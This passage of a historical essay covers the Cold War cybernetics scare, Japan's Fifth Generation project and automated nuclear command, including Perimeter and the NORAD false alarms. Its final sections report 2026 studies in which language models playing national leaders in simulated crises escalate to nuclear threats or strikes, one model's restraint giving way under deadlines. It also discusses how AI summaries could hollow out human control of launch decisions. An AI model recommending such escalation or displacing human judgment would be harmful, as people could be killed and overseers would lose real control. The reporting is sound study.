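The officials who would have had to work under such a system did not want it. Gerovitch's *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (Baltic Worlds, 2009) describes how they obstructed the reform with reviews, revisions and reorganisations until it stopped, because computerised decisions threatened their power. Peters's *How Not to Network a Nation* covers numerous Soviet attempts to build a nationwide network between 1959 and 1989, all of which failed.

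### A briefing interrupted by missiles

The CIA had set up a special branch to study Soviet cybernetics. In August 1961 its senior research staff reported that the Soviets were ready to apply cybernetic control to "the shaping of society as a whole". The agency's task force on the subject later warned that Soviet productivity might rise enough to disrupt world markets. An American reviewer of *Cybernetics in the Service of Communism* suggested in a professional journal that cybernetics might be one of the weapons Nikita Khrushchev had in mind when he threatened to "bury" the West.

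On 15 October 1962 the head of the task force, John J. Ford, gave an informal talk at the house of Defense Secretary Robert McNamara. Attorney General Robert Kennedy was among the guests. Ford warned that the Soviet commitment to cybernetics posed a serious threat to Western society. According to Gerovitch, he captivated his audience until news arrived that the Soviet Union had put missiles in Cuba.

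The officials asked for the rest of the talk anyway. On 17 October Ford sent a summary to Arthur Schlesinger Jr., a historian and special assistant to President Kennedy. Ford wrote as a private citizen, since the CIA had no official position on the matter. He claimed that the communist countries had a joint programme to win the contest with the West through cybernetics, while the United States had "neither a program, nor a philosophy" for it.

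Three days later Schlesinger wrote to Robert Kennedy that the "all-out Soviet commitment to cybernetics" would give the Soviet Union a tremendous advantage. He warned that by 1970 it might have whole complexes of industries controlled by "self-teaching computers", and that if Americans went on neglecting cybernetics, "we are finished". He wrote this at the height of the missile crisis, which may explain some of the tone, but he also took the matter to the President in November, after the crisis had passed.

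### What the panel found

On 28 November 1962 President Kennedy dictated a memorandum asking his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, to set up a panel and compare American and Soviet work. Wiesner was an electrical engineer who regarded Wiener as his mentor, so he knew about cybernetics independently of the CIA. The biophysicist Walter Rosenblith chaired the panel, whose members included the economists Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz, the mathematician John Tukey and the computer scientist Willis Ware. They met several times in 1963. Kennedy's assassination and Wiesner's resignation ended the study.

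Arrow's assessment is the best documented. He judged that Soviet mathematical planning was no more than the operations research (mathematical analysis of business decisions) that American corporations already did. The Soviets were collecting a mass of economic data, but nobody had worked out how to use it well. He thought better intelligence would improve American economic policy more than computers would, and that computers might serve merely as "a mystical symbol of accuracy". The source notes in Baltic Worlds show that Arrow wrote this to Walter Heller, another of Kennedy's advisers, on 1 November 1962, almost four weeks before Kennedy asked for the panel. Schlesinger's papers include a copy.

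Herbert Simon, a pioneer of artificial intelligence who also took part in the panel, recalled in his memoirs that it had reported that the CIA's document was "a fairy story". He joked that the members had been too honest, because a dangerous Soviet project would have brought American AI research all the money it could use. Simon was writing almost thirty years later, and his story makes the panel look good. But his account fits Arrow's letter, and it also fits Wiesner's 1964 visit to the Soviet Union, where the only modern automated factory Wiesner could find bottled champagne.

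Others continued to warn about Soviet cybernetics. In February 1963 Wiesner received a manuscript by the Hungarian émigré George Paloczi-Horvath, who predicted that Americans would soon worry about a "computer-gap" and a "programmer-gap" as they had about missiles. Wiesner thought the idea of a cybernetics gap ridiculous, but he sponsored the author's further research. A year later the CIA sent a secret report on Soviet cybernetics to about a hundred people across the government. Colonel Raymond Sleeper, commander of the Air Force's Foreign Technology Division, gave the most extreme warning, writing in 1967 that unless Americans understood what was happening, a command centre in Moscow might impose the system on them.

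### Three hundred and fifty centres and nine computers

The CIA's reports show how its analysts went wrong. In a July report, the CIA (1964) rated Soviet research on artificial intelligence about as advanced as American research, and expected it to progress at least as fast. The analysts relied chiefly on what Soviet scientists had published, which included lively debates. At a Moscow conference in June 1962, for example, about 1,000 specialists considered whether a machine could think. The analysts took this "unusual freedom of open discussion" as proof that the regime considered the subject important.

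That inference is weak. Officials may let scientists argue because they do not much care who wins, and the Soviet government kept secret the military computing it valued most. If the journals had printed nothing, an analyst could have reached the same conclusion by reading the silence as a sign of a hidden programme, so what they did print does little to support it.

The CIA's *Major Developments in the SovBloc Cybernetics Programs in 1965* (1966) reported that analysts had noticed more than 100 new computer centres in a single year, some of which might one day join several thousand others in a "Unified Information Network". According to Baltic Worlds, the agency identified 350 centres that "might become nodes" in the nervous system of the Soviet government. Gerovitch contrasts this with the nine computers in all of Lithuania in 1968.

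The CIA's count may have been quite accurate despite this contrast. Lithuania had about 1.3% of the Soviet population, so an even spread would have given it four or five of the 350 centres, and nine computers would have been enough to equip them. A census in January 1970 found about 5,500 computers in the Soviet Union, compared with 62,500 in the United States, so the United States actually had about eleven times as many.

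It was a mistake to call the centres nodes, because most had a single machine with no link to any other, and the organisations that owned these machines did not intend to share them. In 1964 the CIA had reported that architects were drawing up plans for the network's Moscow headquarters, on a site already chosen. But the Central Economic Mathematical Institute, which was supposed to develop the system, occupied a few rooms and had no computer. In 1967 it received its first, a slow and unreliable Ural-14B, which it installed in a local high school. Its first network linked that machine to one in Leningrad.

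In the mid-1960s the institute's economists asked the Ministry of Defence to share a network it was building for itself. Ministry staff replied that they got all the money they asked for, that the economists got none, and that neither would get any if the two cooperated. An analyst would have learned more about Soviet policy from this exchange than from many books on cybernetics.

Gerovitch concludes that the CIA mistook the enthusiasm of Soviet cyberneticians for government policy. The analysts had some excuse, because the official Party Programme promised computers throughout industry. But the party could promise computers without paying for them or making its ministries give up any power. The agency's written reports were also more cautious than the talk around them. The 1964 report said that nobody could yet evaluate what artificial intelligence might achieve, and the 1966 report described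 the Soviets as "still at an early stage" in building their network. The enthusiasts' message nevertheless passed through the CIA analysts to the White House, and the panel was given Schlesinger's letter, which had no such qualifications.

When the Soviet government brought computers into management in the 1970s, each ministry built its own incompatible system. According to Nautilus, the number of documents circulating in the economy rose from about 4 billion a year in the early 1970s to about 800 billion by the mid-1980s. A factory manager needed more than 60 signatures to make an ordinary flat iron.

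### Did the scare help to create the Internet?

The scare clearly influenced one decision, Kennedy's order to set up the panel. He gave it soon after hearing the warning from Schlesinger, and in his memorandum he asked for exactly the comparison the warning called for. Nobody has suggested another reason for a president to want a study of cybernetics that month. The panel passes all four tests for influence. But Kennedy only ordered a study, and the people who carried it out thought the warning was wrong.

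Gerovitch argues that the cybernetics scare focused American science administrators' attention on how people and machines interact. From 1963 the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), part of the Defense Department, generously funded research on artificial intelligence and on computers that many people could use at once. Its computing office later built the ARPANET, which went online in 1969 and eventually grew into the Internet. If Gerovitch is right, a mistaken fear of a Soviet network helped to produce the ARPANET.

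J. C. R. Licklider, the psychologist who ran the computing office, very probably heard about the scare. He divided his time between ARPA and Wiesner's office, and he had worked closely with two members of the panel, Rosenblith and the psychologist George Miller. But the dates weaken the claim. Licklider had described a network of "thinking centers" in a 1960 article, and he started at ARPA at the beginning of October 1962, two weeks before Ford's talk at McNamara's house. He therefore had both the idea and the job before the alarm reached the White House.

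Licklider's stated reasons do not support the claim either. He recalled telling Pentagon officials that military command was essentially a problem of people interacting with computers, and that it was ridiculous to run it on machines that processed jobs in batches. In 1963 he urged the groups he funded to make their systems compatible so that they could exchange data. Robert Taylor, who headed the office from 1965 to 1969, wanted to connect research groups that could not use one another's computers. Neither man needed a Soviet threat to see these problems, and no known document shows ARPA asking for money because of Soviet cybernetics.

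The scare could still have helped slightly by making Licklider's superiors readier to approve his budget. It may also have harmed cybernetics. The cybernetician Heinz von Foerster recalled that American funders neglected the field afterwards, and Gerovitch thinks its association with communism was partly to blame. The evidence for this harm is largely the memory of a man who had lost funding himself, but the claim is at least as plausible as the one about the ARPANET.

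### Japan's fifth generation

Twenty years after Ford's talk, American computer scientists faced a rival with much better engineers and factories. In October 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry invited foreign experts to Tokyo and described a ten-year plan for a "fifth generation" of computers. Earlier generations had differed mainly in their parts, from valves to large integrated circuits. The new computers would draw conclusions from stored knowledge, understand speech and pictures, and translate between languages. The planners aimed for between 100 million and a billion logical inferences per second, each roughly one step in a chain of deduction. Existing machines managed at most about 100,000.

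In 1983 Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford University, and the writer Pamela McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation*. They warned that the Japanese plan threatened America's lead in computing and called for a national response. Feigenbaum had helped found companies that sold expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's knowledge written as rules. He stood to gain from such a response, as Simon had in 1963, although this does not show he was wrong.

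In October 1983 ARPA, by then called DARPA, published its plan for the Strategic Computing Initiative. It proposed to spend $50 million in the first year and about $600 million over five years on better chips, computers with many processors, and AI software. Three military projects would use this technology: a self-driving vehicle for the army, an electronic assistant for air force pilots, and a system to help navy commanders manage a battle.

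| | Fifth Generation | Strategic Computing |
|---|---|---|
| Country and years | Japan, 1982–1992 | United States, 1983–1993 |
| Government spending | A little over ¥50 billion, about $400 million | About $1 billion |
| Main stated reasons | To lead in computing instead of following IBM; to raise productivity in offices; to cope with an ageing population | To help commanders and pilots in battles too fast and complex for existing computers; to keep the American lead |
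| Outcome | Working parallel machines, almost no commercial use | Advances in chips and parallel computers; no general machine intelligence |

The Japanese engineers built their machines, and by 1992 the fastest had roughly reached the lower of the two speed targets. But the machines ran unusual software that few people outside the project wanted, and cheap general-purpose computers had improved so quickly that specialised ones offered little advantage. None of the Japanese machines could hold an ordinary conversation. In 1992 the ministry offered the software free to anyone.

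Strategic Computing fell short in a similar way. DARPA's driverless vehicle could follow roads slowly, but it never became the battlefield scout the agency had promised. In the late 1980s DARPA moved money from AI to faster parallel computers.

Fear of Japan probably affected the timing of the American programme and how it was promoted, and perhaps the size of its budget, but the programme would quite likely have existed without it. DARPA's officials knew of the Tokyo plan and published their own two years after it. Supporters of Strategic Computing also cited Japan in public, but they were asking Congress for money. In their history *Strategic Computing* (2002), Alex Roland and Philip Shiman give much of the credit to Robert Kahn, who headed the agency's computing office and wanted to strengthen American computing research as a whole. The agency's director, Robert Cooper, insisted on military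 applications, which were easier to sell. President Reagan was also increasing defence spending quickly, so the agency could have expected more money even if the Japanese had announced nothing.

Japan's influence is clearer in Britain. A British delegation attended the Tokyo conference and came home alarmed, and the government appointed a committee under John Alvey of British Telecom. The committee reported in 1982, and the programme named after Alvey began the next year with £350 million, of which the government supplied £200 million. Japan was not the only reason for the programme, since British officials were already anxious about their computer industry, but the committee and the funding followed the delegation's visit closely enough to indicate that it was a large one.

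### What a gap claim contains

Schlesinger in 1962 and Feigenbaum and McCorduck in 1983 made much the same argument. They said that a rival had a plan that would give it a new capability by a certain date, that this capability would decide the contest, and that the United States had nothing to match it and so must start a large programme of its own at once. In both cases there was good evidence that the rival had a plan, but the evidence was weaker for each later step. This is easy to miss because a published plan, with its diagrams and dates, makes the later steps seem as well supported as the first.

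| Step | Soviet cybernetics | Fifth Generation | A check available at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival has a plan | True: the Party endorsed cybernetics in 1961 | True: the ministry announced it in 1981 | Find out who controls the budget and who would lose power |
| The plan will work by a stated date | False: the network never appeared | Partly true: the machines worked, but most of the promised abilities did not appear | Ask what is running now, and compare it with the schedule |
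| The capability will be decisive | Doubtful: Arrow saw no great advantage in it | False: ordinary computers were good enough | Ask what the rival could do with it that others could not |
| We have nothing to match it | False: American firms did similar work | False: American firms and laboratories led in most of computing | Count both sides by the same rule |
| Only a crash programme will do | Wiesner's panel did not think so | Britain and the United States spent heavily | Cost the alternatives, including waiting |

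The fourth step is the easiest to get wrong, because a state that centralises its research appears to do more of it. Ford was right that the United States had no national cybernetics programme, but American companies and universities were using thousands of computers to work on many of the same problems under other names. An analyst who counted only programmes would therefore find a Soviet lead, despite the enormous American lead in computers.

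A comparison of spending gives a similar result for Japan. The Fifth Generation project cost the Japanese government about $40 million a year, while IBM alone was spending well over $2 billion a year on research and development in the early 1980s, at least fifty times as much. Japanese companies also had large research budgets, so this comparison does not prove that Japan was behind, but it makes it unlikely that the project by itself could have taken the lead from the whole American industry. People could have made the same comparison in 1983 using IBM's annual report.

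Asking to see what was running would have exposed the Soviet claim by the end of 1964. The CIA had few ways to inspect a Moscow institute, but Wiesner managed to visit factories, and an agent or a talkative engineer could have revealed that no cable connected the computer centres. The Japanese project was open to foreign visitors. At a second Tokyo conference, in November 1984, its engineers showed their first inference machine, which ran at about 30,000 inferences per second. This was about as fast as a good logic program on a large American computer of the time, and thousands of times slower than the final target. First prototypes are often slow, so the result was no reason to dismiss the project, but it was a good reason to stop describing the fifth generation as nearly complete. By then, Britain and the United States had already committed their money.

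These checks would not always have reassured people. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched a satellite before the United States did, and anyone with a suitable short-wave radio could hear its signal as it passed overhead.

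## Machines in command of nuclear weapons

The rocket that put Sputnik into orbit in October 1957 was a missile Soviet engineers had designed to carry a hydrogen bomb to the United States. It could cover that distance in about half an hour instead of the hours a bomber needed, and it could not be recalled if the order proved to be a mistake, as a bomber crew could.

According to *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a National Security Archive collection of declassified documents, American radars of the early 1960s gave about 15 minutes' warning of a missile attack. Satellites later raised this to 25 to 30 minutes, but a submarine launch off the coast left only three to seven. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, estimated that the president would also have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. No staff could telephone radar stations from Greenland to Alaska,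 compare their reports and brief the president in that time. In 1980 talking points published by the Archive, Pentagon officials explained that short flight times made a semi-automated warning system necessary. Although Norbert Wiener had worried about machines too fast for people to interrupt, people needed machines to manage weapons this fast.

There was also a theoretical reason to automate the reply. Once an enemy has destroyed a country's cities, retaliating will not bring them back, and an enemy who expects the survivors to see this may not fear retaliation. Suppose an attacker would gain *G* if the victim did nothing and lose *L* if the victim struck back, and let *p* be the probability that the victim strikes back. Attacking is a bad bet when *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *G*, which means when

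*p* > *G* / (*G* + *L*).

A machine that nobody can switch off raises *p*, the attacker's estimate of the chance of retaliation, almost to 1. But if he would lose 99 times as much from retaliation as he could gain from the attack, *p* only has to exceed 1% to deter him. Most attackers would already put the chance of retaliation for a direct attack far higher than that, so the machine adds little deterrence. It would add more against a smaller provocation, such as the seizure of an ally's city, since few people would believe that a president would start a nuclear war over it.

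### Kahn's Doomsday Machine

Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, described an extreme form of automatic retaliation in his book *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). Air Force Magazine later reprinted the passage as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (Kahn, 2014). Kahn asked readers to assume that for $10 billion the United States could build a device whose only function was to destroy all human life. Engineers would bury it thousands of feet underground and connect it to a computer that received signals from hundreds of sensors around the country. If, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the United States, the computer would set off the device.

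According to *Herman Kahn* (Wohlstetter, 2010), Kahn thought a good deterrent should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, non-accident-prone and controllable. The Doomsday Machine would have been about as frightening and inexorable as a deterrent could be. It would also have been persuasive, because any Soviet leader could have understood it, and cheap, because its $10 billion cost was only about a fifth of annual US defence spending at the time. Kahn was less sure about accidents, and mentioned coding errors as "an important technical consideration". He rejected the machine because nobody could control it. If deterrence failed, it would kill too many people, and "too automatically".

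Kahn thought that even a Doomsday Machine under the reliable control of national leaders was "not controllable enough", because neither the United States nor its allies would spend billions to give a few individuals the power of life and death over the whole world. He objected to the weapon's size as well as its automation, and a promise to keep a person in charge addresses only the automation.

To deter lesser provocations, Kahn imagined a "Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine". The United States would publish a criminal code for the Soviet Union, and a computer well informed about world affairs would blow up the world if it detected a violation. Kahn expected the Soviets to rush to build their own machine and publish their own code. The two codes would almost certainly conflict, since the first paragraph of each would probably forbid the other side from building a Doomsday Machine. The joke makes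 the serious point that governments can no longer compromise over incompatible threats once they have handed them to machines that nobody can switch off.

Kahn reported that almost everyone he asked found the Doomsday Machine unacceptable. He had been wary of discussing it in case "some colonel" wrote an official requirement for one. People also disliked much smaller risks of accident. Wohlstetter reported that when Kahn offered a choice between an invulnerable system with a 1% risk of accidental war and one that was safe from accidents but vulnerable to a clever attack, most people chose the second. They had good reason to, at least if the 1% is an annual risk, because the chance of an accidental war over fifty years would then be about 40%.

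### How much real systems left to people

The US Air Force began operating SAGE (Semi-Automatic Ground Environment) in 1958 to defend the country against bombers. Radar stations sent their data over telephone lines to large computers, which combined them into a single picture. Officers used this picture, displayed on screens, to decide which aircraft were hostile and what to send against them. The computer then calculated the interception, and could steer a fighter through its autopilot or guide Bomarc missiles, some of which carried nuclear warheads.

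American bombers had a safeguard that missiles lack. Wohlstetter cites a 1958 news report, which Kahn had discussed, about the "fail-safe" procedure. In an alert, the bombers would fly to a holding point and go no further without "additional, unequivocal orders", which only the president could give. A false alarm could therefore send the planes up without starting a war.

Launch on warning means firing missiles when sensors indicate an attack, before any enemy warhead has landed, so that the enemy cannot destroy them on the ground. The president still decides, but he has only minutes and cannot wait for an explosion, the best evidence of an attack. According to the National Security Archive, Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command, believed that safeguards weakened once American planners adopted such an option in the late 1970s. Until then, they had required confirmation that an attack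 was in progress or had happened.

The Soviet Union built the closest thing to Kahn's machine. Its leaders feared that an American strike might kill them before they could order retaliation, so they developed a system called Perimeter in the 1980s. According to the National Security Archive, Perimeter was activated under specified conditions, such as nuclear explosions combined with a loss of contact with the country's leaders. A few officers in a deep bunker could then launch command rockets, which would transmit launch orders to the missiles in their silos.

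Accounts of the officers' role differ. Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, told an American interviewer in 1992 about a system that would launch every missile automatically when sensors detected the light, radiation and pressure of nuclear explosions. Valery Yarynich, a colonel who had worked on Perimeter, said Soviet planners had considered a fully automatic version and rejected it. Yarynich's account is more detailed, and the journalist David Hoffman supports it in his book *The Dead Hand*. But Russia has not released the documents that could settle the question, and the two men may have been describing different designs. Blair was uneasy even about the version with officers, because it left launch orders to a few people "with so much automation".

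Yarynich also argued that Perimeter made war less likely, because a leader who trusted it to retaliate after his death could wait if a warning looked doubtful. This is a good argument, and it explains why the Soviet government kept the system secret, even though secrecy would have made no sense for a deterrent like Kahn's. But officers in the bunker would receive their authority only when they could no longer reach anyone to ask whether the war was real.

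### Four false alarms

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado collected data from American warning sensors and sent its analysis to other command posts. These included the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles.

| Date | What went wrong | How long it lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979 | Data from a simulated attack entered NORAD's live system | Three minutes of false data; eight minutes until NORAD was confident | Satellites and radars showed no launches |
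| 3 June 1980 | A faulty circuit put 2s in place of zeros in NORAD's messages | About half an hour | The sensors showed nothing, and the displays contradicted one another |
| 6 June 1980 | The fault returned while NORAD was trying to reproduce it | About a quarter of an hour | The sensors again showed nothing |
| 26 September 1983 | A new Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight on high clouds for missile launches | Petrov was certain after 23 minutes, by his own account | Petrov judged the warning false and did not pass it on |

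In November 1979, according to the National Security Archive, screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles on their way, in a pattern that military programmers had designed to look real. NORAD sent up ten fighters, and the president's emergency command plane took off without him. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* explains that officers then checked the raw satellite data and called the radar stations, and that neither source showed an attack. According to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, this took eight minutes, which was longer than Brzezinski thought a president would have.

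NORAD never found out exactly what had happened. In a report that the National Security Archive has published, NORAD's investigators wrote that they could not reproduce the failure and left open whether the cause was human error, computer error or both. Congress's auditors, the GAO, reported in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* that NORAD had since built a separate site for testing software.

The best-known story about the November alarm may actually be about the alarm of 3 June 1980. Robert Gates, who later directed the CIA, wrote that Brzezinski's military assistant, William Odom, woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 missiles and then 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling President Carter when Odom rang again to cancel the warning. But the November alarm seems to have come during the American morning, when Brzezinski would have been at work, whereas the June alarm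 came in the middle of the night. Odom had received another false warning, of a missile launched from a submarine off Oregon. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* quotes him telling Brzezinski that it made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes".

Two senators investigated the alarms of June 1980. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), they explained that NORAD constantly sent test messages to the other command posts to check the lines. These messages had the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A 46-cent circuit failed and randomly replaced some of the zeros with 2s. NORAD could not see the mistake because it had no display of what it was sending.

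At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, Strategic Air Command's screen showed two missiles from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed more. The duty controller ordered bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. Within minutes every command post had concluded that the data were wrong, but the alert procedures continued. A Pentagon officer called a higher-level conference to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. The conference automatically put the Pacific Command's airborne command post on alert, and the plane took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat.

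Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov had less information in 1983. According to the Arms Control Association, the new warning system reported five American missiles, and Petrov, by his own account, defied protocol and refused to pass the alert to Moscow because he reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with so few.

### What the officers' record proves

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the system as a whole had worked in June 1980 because "the human part correctly evaluated" what the electronics got wrong. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter to expect more false alerts but assured him that "human safeguards" would prevent any irretrievable action, and people did stop the alarm in every case.

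But the officers' record covers only false warnings, and an officer also has to recognize a real attack. Hart and Goldwater counted 3,850 missile display conferences, the lowest level of alert, between January 1979 and June 1980, or about seven a day. Only four led to the next level, and none to the highest, which would have brought in the president. Since no attack came, an officer who called every warning false without looking at it would also have had a perfect record. The senators saw this weakness and asked whether the controllers could have dealt with a real attack that followed a burst of false data.

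The officers were also helped by circumstances that might not recur. The false numbers in June 1980 made no sense, and those in November 1979 made sense but contradicted the sensors. Petrov relied on the small number of missiles, and his argument would have failed if his computer had shown 1,400, as NORAD's did. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive summarises, says officials might have been much jumpier if the Soviets had been testing missiles or if relations with Moscow had been worse. He blames the design of the command system, and thinks officials prefer to blame a 46-cent chip or the person who loaded the wrong tape. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* credits luck as well as safeguards.

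Soviet officers might also have seen the American response and mistaken it for preparations for an attack. When a journalist asked about such a chain reaction, an American defence official could only hope that the Soviets had "the safeguards we do".

The alarms show that people can be a safeguard when, like these officers, they have a source of information that does not depend on the faulty machine, a few minutes to consult it, and a first response they can reverse. Strategic Air Command's controller had less freedom than the others and acted almost automatically, because his instructions were to alert the crews at any sign of attack. After June the Air Force told him that under most conditions he should compare NORAD's data with data straight from the sensors, and this change probably did more for safety than his presence had before.

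### Films, a directive and a shield in space

Novelists and film-makers had been describing such failures since the early 1960s. In Eugene Burdick and Harvey Wheeler's novel *Fail-Safe* (1962), an electrical fault sends American bombers past their holding point to Moscow, and the president destroys New York to prove that the attack was an accident. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), a mad general orders an attack that triggers an unannounced Soviet Doomsday Machine, which ends the world. According to Wang's *Herman Kahn and the Bomb* (2014), Kubrick took the machine's name from Kahn's book and met Kahn several times. The film made Kahn seem to advocate a device he had rejected. In D. F. Jones's *Colossus*, filmed in 1970, humans surrender control more completely. The president gives a sealed computer sole control of American missiles because it has no emotions. It joins its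 Soviet counterpart, and the two machines use the missiles to make people obey.

Daniel Ellsberg, who had worked on nuclear war plans at RAND, called *Dr. Strangelove* "basically a documentary", according to Common Dreams. But there is no good evidence that any of these stories changed nuclear policy. President Kennedy ordered electronic locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe in June 1962, four months before *Fail-Safe* came out. The stories seem to have worried the Air Force, since both *Dr. Strangelove* and the film of *Fail-Safe* carry a notice that Air Force safeguards would prevent such events.

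There is much stronger evidence for the influence of *WarGames* (1983), in which a teenager connects his home computer to NORAD's and starts a simulated attack that officers take for a real one. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan's book *Dark Territory*, President Reagan watched the film at Camp David on the weekend of its release, and a few days later asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether anything like it could happen. Vessey reported that the problem was much worse than the president thought. In September 1984 Reagan signed directive NSDD-145, which set a national policy for protecting government computers and communications.

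Reagan had certainly met the framing before he acted, and his question to Vessey comes close to giving it as a reason. The rival explanation is that specialists had been pressing for computer security since the 1960s. One of them, Willis Ware, was a member of Kennedy's panel on Soviet cybernetics and had advised the film's writers. The film probably brought the directive forward by getting the president's attention, and the specialists supplied its content. But NSDD-145 deals with intruders and did nothing about the danger of putting a computer in charge of missiles, which the Air Force does in the film because too many crews refused to turn their keys in a test. The officer in the film has five minutes to decide whether to believe his screen, and Campbell (1985), in *Nuclear War and Computer-Generated Nuclear Alerts*, drew the lesson that the directive left out.

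In March 1983, a few months before the film's release, Reagan had announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shield the country from nuclear missiles. He had not consulted his cabinet. *A Shield in Space?* (Lakoff and York, 1989) calls the project a case of "misplaced faith in the promise of technological salvation". The best time to hit a missile is while its engines are burning, before it releases its warheads and decoys, but this phase lasts only about three to five minutes. Detecting the launch and aiming would take up part of that time, so a computer would almost certainly have had to decide when to fire.

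The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from the project's advisory panel on computing in 1985. He argued that nobody could ever trust the software, because the enemy would choose the conditions in which it had to work and nobody could test it in a real attack. The rest of the panel replied that a loosely connected network of defensive stations could keep working if some of them failed. This design would have limited the damage from an error in one station, but it did not solve the testing problem Parnas had raised, since every station could contain the same error.

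An interceptor fired by mistake would hit nothing or perhaps a satellite, which is far less serious than launching a missile at a city, though in a crisis the other side might take it for the start of an attack. Critics of the shield sometimes blurred this difference by writing as though a computer would decide whether to start a nuclear war. The United States never deployed the shield. Besides the dispute over computers, the weapons did not work well enough, the cost was enormous, and the Soviet Union collapsed.

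### Promises of human control

On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They did not define human control or say how it would be checked. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) counts seven nuclear-armed states that have made a similar commitment in some form. The other two nuclear-armed states are Israel and North Korea.

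These promises are worth having, but the leaders probably gave up little by making them, because few presidents want a machine to take their most important decision. The promises are therefore weak evidence that warnings about AI changed anyone's mind. They also leave a large gap because, as Jensen and colleagues point out, language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, may still shape the assessments and options that reach a decision-maker. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States had gone further than the Lima statement by promising to keep a person in the loop for actions critical to "informing" the president's decision as well as those critical to carrying it out.

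### Language models in a simulated crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at once, and the program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one to simulate an accident.

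At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. At least one side threatened a full strategic strike in 76%. All-out war happened three times, twice because of the accident rule. In one of those two cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen nuclear strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets". No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession. Opponents backed down after only 25% of nuclear threats and strikes.

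GPT-5.2 played very differently under a deadline. In open-ended games against the other models, it rarely used nuclear weapons and lost every time. When the scenario set a time limit, it used them in every game and won 75% of its matches. Payne suspects that training made GPT-5.2 restrained, but that enough urgency can overcome this restraint. He acknowledges that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this.

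The design pushed the models towards escalation. Payne rewarded victory, told one side that its leader was unpredictable, and in some scenarios warned that the opportunity might not come again. A model that conceded would usually have lost the game, whereas a real leader who concedes may save his country. The scenarios also varied with the deadlines, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story. The study had no human players for comparison, and newer models have since replaced all three that it tested. The results are good evidence that a model's restraint in one setting need not carry over to another, but they are a poor guide to how often a model would recommend a nuclear strike to a real government.

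Jensen and colleagues, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, used a simpler test. International-relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The team varied the country and the wording to produce 9,514 prompts, and gave each one to eight models five times, changing the order of the answer choices. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% (ERNIE, from China's Baidu) to 23% (GLM, from another Chinese developer). Most of these were threats. Gemini, the model most likely to choose nuclear use, did so in 1.9% of its answers, but it was also the most likely to advise no escalation.

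These rates look far lower than Payne's, but some of the difference arises because each of his games involved many decisions. The games lasted about 16 turns on average, with two decisions per turn. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of games would include it. The opponent's moves and the reward for winning could account for much of the rest of the difference. A government that wants advice throughout a crisis would use a model more as Payne did, asking it repeatedly as the situation changes.

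The most useful result for an official may be that all five runs gave the same answer for only 43% of the escalation prompts, even though only the order of the options changed. An adviser who asks once gets a confident recommendation, with no sign that the same question might produce a different one. The models' advice also depended on the country, with seven of the eight choosing nuclear options most often when the country was North Korea. Jensen and colleagues note that such differences may be strategically appropriate, but their test cannot show whether they are. The test also forced the models to pick from a fixed list, which is not how an official would normally use a model.

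### Approving a decision and making one

A president who has three minutes, one recommendation from a machine and no other information has formal control over nuclear weapons, but his only basis for refusing would be a general distrust of machines. The data-labelling experiment in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests that he would be inclined to accept the recommendation.

AI could weaken his position without anyone breaking the promise made in Lima. The American warning system uses satellites that detect the heat of a missile's engine and radars that track the missile, so one fault is unlikely to affect both. Suppose each produces a convincing false attack on one day in 1,000. If their faults are independent, both will do so on the same day about once in 2,700 years. Suppose now that an AI system summarises both for an officer who sees nothing else, and that it also reports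 a false attack on one day in 1,000. The officer would receive a convincing false warning about every three years, and could not make the comparison that ended the alarm of November 1979.

AI could also give people more control. In 1979, a system that compared the sensors within seconds and reported any disagreement would have saved NORAD several of its eight minutes, giving the president more time to think. Such a system helps only if officers can still see the original data and have permission, which Petrov said he lacked, to act on their doubts.

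A government could find out which kind of control it has by running exercises in which the machine is sometimes wrong. Some warnings would have to be false and others represent real attacks, since officers who reject every proposal are no more in control than officers who approve every one. If officers accept the machine's proposals equally often whether it is right or wrong, the machine is making the decision.

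## Technology driven by competition rather than choice

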